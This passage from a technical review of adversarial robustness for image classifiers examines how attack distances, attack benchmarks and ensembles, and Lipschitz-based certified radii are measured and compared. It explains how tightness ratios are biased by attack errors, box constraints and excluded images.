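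For the factor of 1.461, the best estimates of σ were 0.59 on MNIST, 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on a set of German traffic signs. These are between 19% and 45% of the mean reference distance, so a typical image is too far away for the theorem to apply.

If the estimates were right, no image within σ could have an adversarial example closer than t/1.461. Brau and colleagues tested this with DDN, DeepFool and two fixed-budget attacks. They found no exceptions on MNIST or the traffic signs, but they found one each on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the estimated σ was too large for those two datasets.

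The theorem covers the straight line, but its bound also holds for any attack whose distance is at most t. One could therefore find t first, which takes little computation, then run the attack and keep the shorter of the two perturbations.

### Average distances on four datasets

The table gives mean l2 distances from the same experiments and shows how far apart different estimates can be. The line search was run separately for each wrong class.

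| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line along the gradient | 1.645 | 0.740 | 1.093 | 3.665 |
| DeepFool | 1.707 | 0.549 | 0.723 | 3.137 |
| Iterative penalty | 1.325 | 0.416 | 0.493 | 2.620 |

Brau and colleagues standardised the pixel values of at least three of these datasets, so the distances may not be on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Readers can safely compare distances only within a column.

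DeepFool's mean distance is longer than iterative penalty's by 20% on the traffic signs, about 30% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 47% on CIFAR-10. Iterative penalty's distance can't be shorter than the true minimum, so DeepFool's error is at least this large. The table doesn't measure iterative penalty's own error, which would have to be added.

On CIFAR-10, the straight line was on average more than twice as long as the distance found by the iterative penalty method, which exceeds the largest factor in the theorem. On MNIST, the straight-line method found shorter distances than DeepFool, probably because it tries every wrong class.

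### The best distance in a pool of attacks

For large networks, the usual substitute for the true minimum distance is the length of the shortest perturbation that any attack has found. *AttackBench* ranks attacks against this distance. It gives each attack 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image and records the distance to the closest adversarial example the attack visits. The smallest distance across all attacks is the reference for that image.

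The benchmark then plots the share of correctly classified images against the perturbation budget and compares the areas under the curves. This amounts to comparing mean distances with a cap. Let D be the largest reference distance of any image. For the images that the network classifies correctly to begin with, an attack's optimality is

(D − mean attack distance, capped at D) / (D − mean reference distance).

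A score of 1 means the attack matched the reference on every image. The following example uses three images and a pool of two attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The cap D is 0.40 and the mean reference distance is 0.233. Attack A has a mean distance of 0.267, so it scores 0.133/0.167 = 0.80. Attack B's result on the third image counts as 0.40, which gives a capped mean of 0.24 and a score of 0.96. B scores higher than A even though its uncapped mean, 0.307, is larger. B would have got the same score if it had found no adversarial example for the third image.

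If someone adds a third attack that reaches 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the cap falls to 0.20. A's score then halves to 0.40 and B's falls by two thirds to 0.32, which puts A ahead even though neither attack has changed. A high score means that an attack is close to the best of its competitors, but all of them may be far from the true minimum.

The scores are also easy to mistake for percentages of distance. If the most robust image is four times as far from the boundary as the average image, an attack that scores 0.93 has a capped mean distance 21% above the reference.

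*AttackBench* averages the scores over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. In l2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD both scored 92.9%, but DDN took less than half the time. PDGD scored 91.7% and FMN 90.8%. Scores varied much more between versions of the same attack. On ImageNet in l2, one library's APGD scored 95.9% and the original code 36.2%. The library used a loss based on logit differences by default, while the original used cross-entropy. Foolbox's DeepFool scored only 40.6% on CIFAR-10, which fits the large errors in the previous table.

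The main argument for combining attacks is that none scored 100% in any norm, so each missed some of the shortest perturbations that other attacks found.

### Ensembles from the 2026 study

Scionis and colleagues studied which combinations justify the computation they require. They tested 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. They used seven solvers, six of which work in l2: DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and APGDmin. Each run had 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and most solvers also had random restarts and targeted runs.

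The reference distance for each image was the shortest from the whole pool. The greedy procedure described earlier then built the ensembles on 17 of the networks, using the optimality score to measure improvement, and the other 13 served as a test. In l2 it divided the queries among the solvers as follows, with each solver's share including its restarts and targeted runs.

| Solver | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
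|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| APGDmin, both losses | 1,600 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| DDN, FMN, PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DDN is absent, even though it came first in *AttackBench*, because the procedure measures what a run adds to the runs already chosen. Suppose that on two images DDN reaches distances of 0.50 and 0.52, ALMA 0.48 and 0.80, and PDGD 0.90 and 0.50. DDN has by far the lowest average, but ALMA and PDGD together already reach 0.48 and 0.50, so adding DDN improves neither distance.

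Even when the ensemble is empty, the procedure may not choose the best single attack first, because it divides each improvement by the number of queries it took, which favours attacks that make progress early. It also takes its short runs from the beginning of 500-step runs. After 50 of those steps, DDN's step size is still 98% of its starting value, so a DDN run cut off there has hardly begun to settle. The selection is therefore evidence that DDN added little per query beside the other solvers on these networks, but not that DDN is weak when it runs alone to the end.

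Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks for fixed perturbation budgets. The optimality scores below are averages over the 13 test networks. The last two columns compare the 12,000-query ensemble with AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budget for each norm. A positive difference means that the ensemble fooled the networks on more images.

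| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 | Ensemble, 12,000 | Networks where the ensemble did at least as well | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
| l2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| l∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest in l2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at a distance of 3, while the ensemble left 15.5%. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 queries per image there, because it stops once it succeeds, but even the 4,000-query version of the ensemble left 16.8%.

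The optimality scores favour the ensembles somewhat. The reference distances come from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, so a smaller perturbation that the whole pool missed does not lower the ensembles' scores. AutoAttack also had to be run separately at ten budgets per network, and linear interpolation between the results can overstate the robustness it measured.

The l∞ results show that an attack can score well on average and still miss adversarial examples within the budget. The ensembles had the higher average optimality, but AutoAttack did better at the standard budget on 8 of the 13 networks. On one ImageNet network, it left 32.2% of images correctly classified, compared with 33.1% for the largest ensemble. So for at least 0.9% of the images, the ensemble's distance was above the budget even though an adversarial example existed within it.

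### Comparing two upper bounds

The smallest distance found by a pool of attacks is only an upper bound on the true minimum, however many attacks the pool contains. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this, but one of their suggestions relies on more than an upper bound can show. They propose testing a new defence with 4,000 queries and rejecting it as less robust if its robustness curve already lies below an established defence's 12,000-query curve, since more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's true curve may also lie below its measured one, so the comparison doesn't show which defence is more robust.

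This doesn't follow, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound. If attacks find a mean distance of 0.5 on the new network and 0.8 on the old one, the true means could be 0.45 and 0.4. This could happen if the old network's gradients mislead every attack in the pool.

In their example, which compares two CIFAR-10 defences in l∞, the area under one curve is nearly twice the area under the other. With such a large difference, the established defence is probably more robust than the new one, but this conclusion assumes that the attacks work about equally well on both networks. Proving it would require a lower bound on the established defence's true distances that exceeds the attack distances on the new one.

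## Attack distances as reference values for robustness certificates

A certified radius is a proved lower bound on the true distance. Researchers usually divide this radius by an attack distance to estimate how much of the true distance the certificate covers, so any error in the attack distance changes the estimate.

### From a score margin to a certified radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a classifier, the output is the vector of scores, and we measure both changes in the l2 norm.

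A perturbation of length r then moves the score vector by at most Lr. The margin falls fastest if this movement lowers the correct class's score and raises a rival's score by equal amounts. A movement of length s can lower one score by s/√2 and raise another by s/√2, which closes the gap between them by √2·s. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·L·r, and the answer can't change within

certified radius = m(x) / (√2·L).

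*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026), a review of networks built around this bound, gives the version for other norms. The factor √2 becomes 2 in l∞ and 1 in l1. In l2, the factor is also 2 if we know only that each score separately is L-Lipschitz.

The factor √2 can make the certified radius smaller than the true distance, by an amount that depends on how the scores share the change in the margin. The two-pixel classifier with margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 has a margin of 1 and a true distance of 0.2 at (0.6, 0.3). Its scores can be defined in different ways without changing its classifications. If the first score is the whole expression and the second is always zero, L is 5 and the certified radius is 0.141. If the first score is half the expression and the second is the negative of the first, L is 3.54 and the certified radius is exactly 0.2.

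The Lipschitz constant L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one. For example, a layer that doubles the first pixel and halves the second has a constant of 2, and so does a layer that does the reverse. Applied in sequence, they leave the image unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4 and the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be. Designers therefore often build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. In these 1-Lipschitz networks, a certificate takes a single forward pass.

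### The tightness ratio

The tightness ratio of an image is its certified radius divided by its attack distance. It is the product of two fractions:

certified radius / attack distance = (certified radius / true distance) × (true distance / attack distance).

The true minimal distance lies between the certified radius and the attack distance, so dividing the certified radius by the attack distance gives a lower bound on the share of the true distance that the certificate covers. This ratio depends on both the certificate and the attack. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that the attack is perfect and the certificate covers half the true distance, or that the certificate is perfect and the attack distance is twice the true distance.

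For a 1-Lipschitz network, the tightness ratio is also the average rate at which the margin falls between the original image and the attack's final image, divided by the fastest possible rate, √2. The margin falls from m(x) to about zero, so its average rate of fall is m(x) divided by the attack distance.

### Networks designed for a ratio of 1

The certificate would be exact if the margin fell at the fastest possible rate all the way to the nearest boundary point. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) describes networks designed to come close to this. The difference between any two of their scores has a gradient of length 1 at almost every point, so the margin itself is a certified radius.

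They prove that if a score difference is smooth and its gradient has length 1 around the boundary, it equals the distance to the boundary, at least near it. But the only functions that are smooth and have a gradient of length 1 everywhere are affine, so a useful network needs creases, and these can make the certificate too small. In the earlier wedge example, dividing the margin by √2 gives (1 − δ₁ + |δ₂|)/√2, whose gradient has length 1 except on the crease. This rescaled margin is 0.71 at the original image, but the nearest misclassified point, the tip of the wedge, is at a distance of 1.

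The architecture has five convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and a special output layer. The weight matrices have perpendicular rows of length 1, and the activation functions take absolute values or sort pairs of values, so no layer shrinks the gradient. In the output layer, the difference between any two rows of weights has length 1. One version achieves this by dividing a matrix with perpendicular unit rows by √2. The factor √2 has therefore moved from the certificate into the network. The improvement comes from the gradient, which always has the full length that the bound allows.

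Brau and colleagues compared these networks on CIFAR-10 with three existing 1-Lipschitz networks. They trained each kind both on raw pixel values and on values normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They measured the reference distances using DDN with the box constraint and their own iterative penalty method without the constraint. The table gives the mean tightness ratio, with the number of images in brackets.

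| Network | Raw, box, DDN | Normalised, box, DDN | Raw, no box, iterative penalty | Normalised, no box, iterative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.34 (6,669) | 0.21 (7,900) | 0.44 (6,663) | 0.26 (7,904) |
| LargeConvNet | 0.46 (7,219) | 0.36 (2,148) | 0.58 (2,429) | 0.44 (7,933) |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.58 (6,911) | 0.41 (7,838) | 0.74 (6,912) | 0.52 (7,840) |
| Unitary-gradient | 0.71 (7,114) | 0.69 (4,386) | 0.95 (7,117) | 0.96 (7,327) |

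The last row is for one version of the unitary-gradient network. The other versions scored 0.67 to 0.71 with the box and 0.93 to 0.96 without it. In every column, the new networks have the tightest certificates by a wide margin.

This tightness comes with somewhat lower accuracy. With normalised inputs, the unitary-gradient networks classified about 72% to 73% of test images correctly, against 78% to 79% for the other three. With raw inputs the accuracies were similar.

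### Why 0.71 and 0.96 are not comparable

Brau and colleagues give only the first and last columns of the table in the main text. These columns differ in input scaling, box constraint and attack. The two middle columns, which come from the appendix, separate the change in scaling from the other two changes.

Normalisation hardly affects the unitary-gradient network, whose ratio goes from 0.71 to 0.69 with the box and from 0.95 to 0.96 without it. It matters a lot for the other networks. For LipConvNet5, normalisation alone lowers the ratio from 0.74 to 0.52, while removing the box and changing the attack raises it from 0.41 to 0.52. The main text obscures this because the two ratios it gives for LipConvNet5, 0.58 and 0.52, look similar.

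Removing the box and changing the attack together raise the ratio on every network, by 22% to 39%. The study doesn't separate their effects, but we can estimate how much of the increase each would have to cause.

On an affine classifier, a box constraint that blocks pixels holding a share s of the squared gradient multiplies the distance by 1/√(1 − s). The raw results for the unitary-gradient network would require the distance to grow by a third, which corresponds to an s of about 44%. This seems too high for ordinary photographs, where most pixel values are well inside the allowed range.

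DDN's cross-entropy loss is a plausible second cause. In a 1-Lipschitz network the scores are close together, so all wrong classes get substantial weight in the gradient and pull the perturbation away from the nearest boundary. We can calculate the effect in the unitary-gradient networks whose output layer has perpendicular rows, because the gradients of the ten scores are perpendicular and equally long. If the closest wrong class is 0.5 behind the correct class, the other eight are each 0.97 behind, and the gradients stay constant along the way, then the true distance is 0.5. DDN's direction settles 38 degrees away from the direction to the nearest boundary, so the attack reaches the boundary at 0.64, which is 28% too far.

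If Brau and colleagues ran DDN with its standard loss, this error could explain much of the difference between 0.71 and 0.95. Multiplying the logits by 20 before the attack would nearly remove the error, because almost all the weight would go to the closest rival class. Running DDN without the box constraint would show directly how much of the change comes from the attack.

Brau and colleagues' certificate ignores the box constraint, so the fair test of how good it is uses a reference distance computed without that constraint. Measuring how much of the distance to the nearest *valid* misclassified image the certificate covers requires a reference computed with the constraint.

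### A tight certificate can be small

A ratio near 1 means that the certified radius is nearly as large as the attack distance, even if both are tiny. To measure robustness itself without running an attack, researchers use certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε.

The unitary-gradient networks had much higher tightness ratios than the other networks, but on ordinary 32 × 32 images their certified accuracy fell at about the same relative rate as ε increased. In the main comparison they had higher certified accuracy than the others at every ε up to 0.5, but that comparison used images enlarged to 256 × 256. This enlargement turns each pixel into a block of 64, so the same visible change has an l2 norm about eight times as large.

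The competing networks did not benefit from this, because Brau and colleagues first shrank their inputs by keeping one pixel from each block. Summing the pixels in each block and dividing by 8 would also have kept these networks 1-Lipschitz, and could have made their certified radii about eight times as large. The result is therefore weak evidence that the new networks are more robust.

### Biases in a ten-image example

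Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly, and an attack finds misclassified points for eight of them.

| Images | Certified radius | True distance | Attack distance | Share covered | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7–8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9–10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | none | 0.40 | none |

On images 7 and 8, the attack stopped at a boundary point that was not the nearest one. The certificate still covers 80% of the true distance, as on the first six images, but the ratio computed from the attack distance is only 50%. This lowers the average ratio over the eight images from 0.80 to 0.725. An attack error of this kind can only make the certificate look looser than it is.

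Leaving out images 9 and 10 has the opposite effect here, because the certificate covers only 40% of the distance on them. The average share over all ten images is 0.72, and the reported 0.725 is close to it only because the two errors nearly cancel.

If images 9 and 10 each had a certified radius of 0.48, the certificate would cover 96% of their distance, and the average over all ten images would be 0.83. The reported value would still be 0.725, so leaving out the two images would now make the certificate look worse. The direction of this bias depends on the certificates of the images that the study leaves out.

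The box constraint also shifts the ratios. Suppose the nearest boundary points of images 1 to 3 have invalid pixel values, and the nearest valid ones are at distance 0.60. A perfect attack within the box then gives these images a ratio of 0.67 instead of 0.80, and the reported average falls from 0.725 to 0.675, even though the network and its certificates are unchanged.

The tightness ratios for images 9 and 10 are missing, but each must lie between 0 and 1, so we can bound the average. Setting both to 0 gives an average of 0.58, and setting both to 1 gives 0.78. A better attack on these two images alone would produce an average in this range.

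Only the lower limit also applies to the share of the true distance. In the second version of the example, that share is 0.83. It exceeds 0.78 because the attack distances for images 7 and 8 are still too long.

Missing values can also be avoided, because any image that the network assigns to a different class gives an upper bound on the distance. If a photograph assigned to another class is 10 away from image 9, the ratio for image 9 is at least 0.02.

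### Missing images in the unitary-gradient study

Brau and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly and on which the attack converged. Excluding misclassified images is reasonable, since they need no perturbation to be misclassified. Excluding images on which the attack didn't converge can introduce the bias described above, and because the paper gives a single count, readers can't tell how many images each condition removed. It is also unclear what convergence means for DDN, which has no convergence test.

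The unitary-gradient network in the table averaged 70.4% accuracy on raw inputs over four training runs, or about 7,040 of the 10,000 test images. The count of 7,114 is slightly higher, so it probably comes from one of the better runs, and few images can have been missing. The counts in the first and last columns all agree with the accuracies in this way, so missing images probably had little effect on the two sets of results in the main text.

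Some image counts in the middle columns are far too low. LargeConvNet with normalised inputs has 7,933 images for iterative penalty but only 2,148 for DDN. If both rows refer to the same network, at least 5,785 correctly classified images are missing from the DDN result. Its average is 0.36, but it would be 0.10 if those images all had a value of 0, and 0.83 if they all had a value of 1. For the unitary-gradient network with 4,386 images, the same calculation gives a range of 0.41 to 0.81. Brau and colleagues don't explain the gaps. The attack may have failed on those images, or the run may have ended early. If the run ended early and the images were in random order, the averages would be nearly unbiased.

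### A search limit that removes the loosest certificates

Zhang and Frank (2026) had to deal with the same problem in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, which certifies networks that predict a number instead of a class. They use randomised smoothing, which replaces the network's prediction with its average over many noisy copies of the input. In one test, the network predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. The certified radius is the l2 distance within which the averaged prediction can't change by more than 10 degrees, and it holds with a stated probability.

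For comparison, Zhang and Frank used binary search, up to a radius of 5.0, to look for the smallest radius at which projected gradient descent could change the prediction by more than 10 degrees. They ran the attack from five random starts at each radius. On 82 of 100 inputs, the attack radius averaged 0.504 and the certified radius 0.146. The ratio of attack radius to certified radius had a mean of 3.41 and a median of 3.48.

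They excluded the other 18 inputs because the search reached its limit without success. These inputs have the largest attack radii, so leaving them out makes the certificates look tighter. We can estimate the size of this effect from the paper's averages. Over all 100 inputs, the mean certified radius at this noise level was 0.156, so the 18 excluded inputs must have averaged about 0.20. Their attack radii are at least 5.0, so their ratios average at least 25. Including them would raise the mean ratio from 3.41 to at least 7.

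The median would change much less. All 18 inputs rank at the top whatever their exact ratios, so we can compute the median of all 100 without knowing those ratios. Most of the 82 known ratios were between 2 and 5, so the overall median would probably still be in that range.

The failed searches don't prove that these inputs are robust up to 5.0. A poor optimum makes the attack radius too large, because the search misses a harmful perturbation and moves on to larger radii. Zhang and Frank write that it may make the radius too small. The attack also had to keep pixels inside the box, which the certificate doesn't assume, and this too can only increase the ratio.

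Readers also can't convert the average of this ratio into the average of its inverse by taking the reciprocal. In the ten-image example, attack distance divided by certified radius averages 1.44 over the eight images. The reciprocal of 1.44 is 0.69, but certified radius divided by attack distance averages 0.725.

### Using attacks to find false certificates

An attack distance below the certified radius indicates an error. If the network does misclassify the attack's final image, and both numbers use the same norm, pixel scale and constraints, then the certificate is false because of an error in either the proof or its implementation. The attack doesn't need to find the true minimum to show this, because one misclassified point within the certified radius is enough.

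One difference in constraints is harmless, because an image inside the box also disproves a certificate that ignores the box.

Finlay and colleagues ran a test of this kind by using their log-barrier attack on an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained with the Convex Adversarial Polytope method. The network is guaranteed to misclassify at most 5.82% of test images under l∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Neither the log-barrier attack nor the iterative fast gradient sign method raised the error above 3%, which is consistent with the guarantee.

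Comparing these totals is a weak test, however. On 1,000 images, a guarantee of 5.82% leaves about 58 without a certificate. An attack that fools the network on 30 images stays below 58 even if five of those 30 had certificates, which would prove those five certificates false. Checking each image against its own certificate would reveal the false ones. The log-barrier attack is also a poor choice for l∞, as its later rerun showed.

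Such a test detects errors much more easily when the tightness ratio is close to 1. If an attack normally reaches the boundary at four times the certified radius, as for ResNet9 with normalised inputs, a programming error could triple every certified radius and no attack would contradict it. With a ratio of 0.96, overstating the radii by just 10% would produce contradictions on many images.

Some contradictions between certificates and attack distances come from the attack. In the unitary-gradient study, the iterative penalty method gave lower distances than expected for fewer than 20 images, which Brau and colleagues attribute to a failure to converge. A run that stops before it reaches the boundary returns a perturbation that doesn't fool the network, so its length is not an attack distance. Evaluating the network once on the final image is enough to distinguish such a run from a successful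 attack.

Zhang and Frank found two inputs on which the certified radius was larger than the attack radius, by factors of 2.6 and 1.5. They attribute this to sampling error, since their certificates hold with 95% probability, which allows for two failures in 100. This may be right, but it is worth checking, because the attack radius is typically 3.4 times the certified one. An ordinary estimation error wouldn't make the certified radius larger than the attack radius, let alone 2.6 times larger.

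The two calculations also average angles differently. The attack uses a circular mean, so 175 and −175 degrees average to 180, while the certificate uses an arithmetic mean, which gives 0. Recomputing both radii for these two inputs with the same kind of mean and many more noise samples would show whether the certificates were wrong.

### Proving an upper bound without an attack

A reference distance can also be computed without a search. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive lower and upper bounds on the minimal adversarial distance from the gradient at the original image and a limit C on how fast the gradient can change. They call the upper bound an attack certificate.

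Let m be the margin at the image and g the l2 norm of its gradient. After a step of length t straight down the gradient, the margin is at most m − gt + Ct²/2. If this expression reaches zero, the step has certainly reached the boundary. In any direction, the margin is at least m − gt − Ct²/2, so the boundary can't be closer than the point where this second expression reaches zero. Solving for t gives

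(√(g² + 2Cm) − g) / C ≤ true distance ≤ (g − √(g² − 2Cm)) / C.

When there are several wrong classes, we compute each bound for every wrong class and take its smallest value. The upper bound exists only if 2Cm is at most g², so the image has to be close to the boundary or the network has to be nearly affine.

In the earlier curved example, with margin 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂², m and g are both 1 at the original image and C is 4. The lower bound is 0.50, compared with a true distance of 0.66, but there is no upper bound because 2Cm is 8. If we start 80% of the way to the nearest boundary point, both bounds exist:

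0.130 ≤ 0.132 ≤ 0.172.

There the certificate is 98% of the true distance but only 75% of the upper bound. A proved upper bound far above the true distance makes a certificate look loose, just as a weak attack does.

Entesari and colleagues tested this on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to have low curvature. The network classified 56.19% of the test images correctly, and 47.16% were certified robust at an l2 distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. The method proved an upper bound for 808 images, about 14% of those classified correctly. For 645 of them the bound was at most 36/255, so between 47.16% and 49.74% of the test images are robust at this distance.

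Projected gradient descent did better, leaving 48.46% of images correctly classified, which narrows the range to 1.3 percentage points. Its result is just as certain, because a misclassified image is itself a proof. The formula, however, needs no search or tuning, and it is always clear whether it applies. It requires a gradient that changes at a limited rate, which rules out ReLU networks.

### What to state with a tightness ratio

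A reader can interpret a tightness ratio only with the following information.

1. **The distances.** The norm, the scale of the pixel values, and whether the certificate and the attack each assume the box constraint.
2. **The certificate.** How the authors obtained the Lipschitz constant, which factor (√2, 2 or 1) they used, and the confidence level if the certificate is statistical.
3. **The attack.** Its loss function, number of steps, random starts and any search limit, and whether the authors checked the final image with the network. For 1-Lipschitz networks, the scale of the logits also matters if the loss is cross-entropy.
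4. **The images.** Separate counts of those tested, those classified correctly, those on which the attack found a misclassified point, and those left out for any other reason.
5. **The missing images.** The range of averages obtained by counting them as 0 and as 1, or a median that ranks them at the loose end if the attack found nothing up to its limit.
6. **The form of the average.** Which distance is on top, and whether the figure is an average of ratios or a ratio of averages.
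7. **The contradictions.** The number of images with an attack distance below the certified radius, and the result of checking each one.
8. **The size of the certificates.** Certified robust accuracy at several distances, since a ratio near 1 can go with very small radii.
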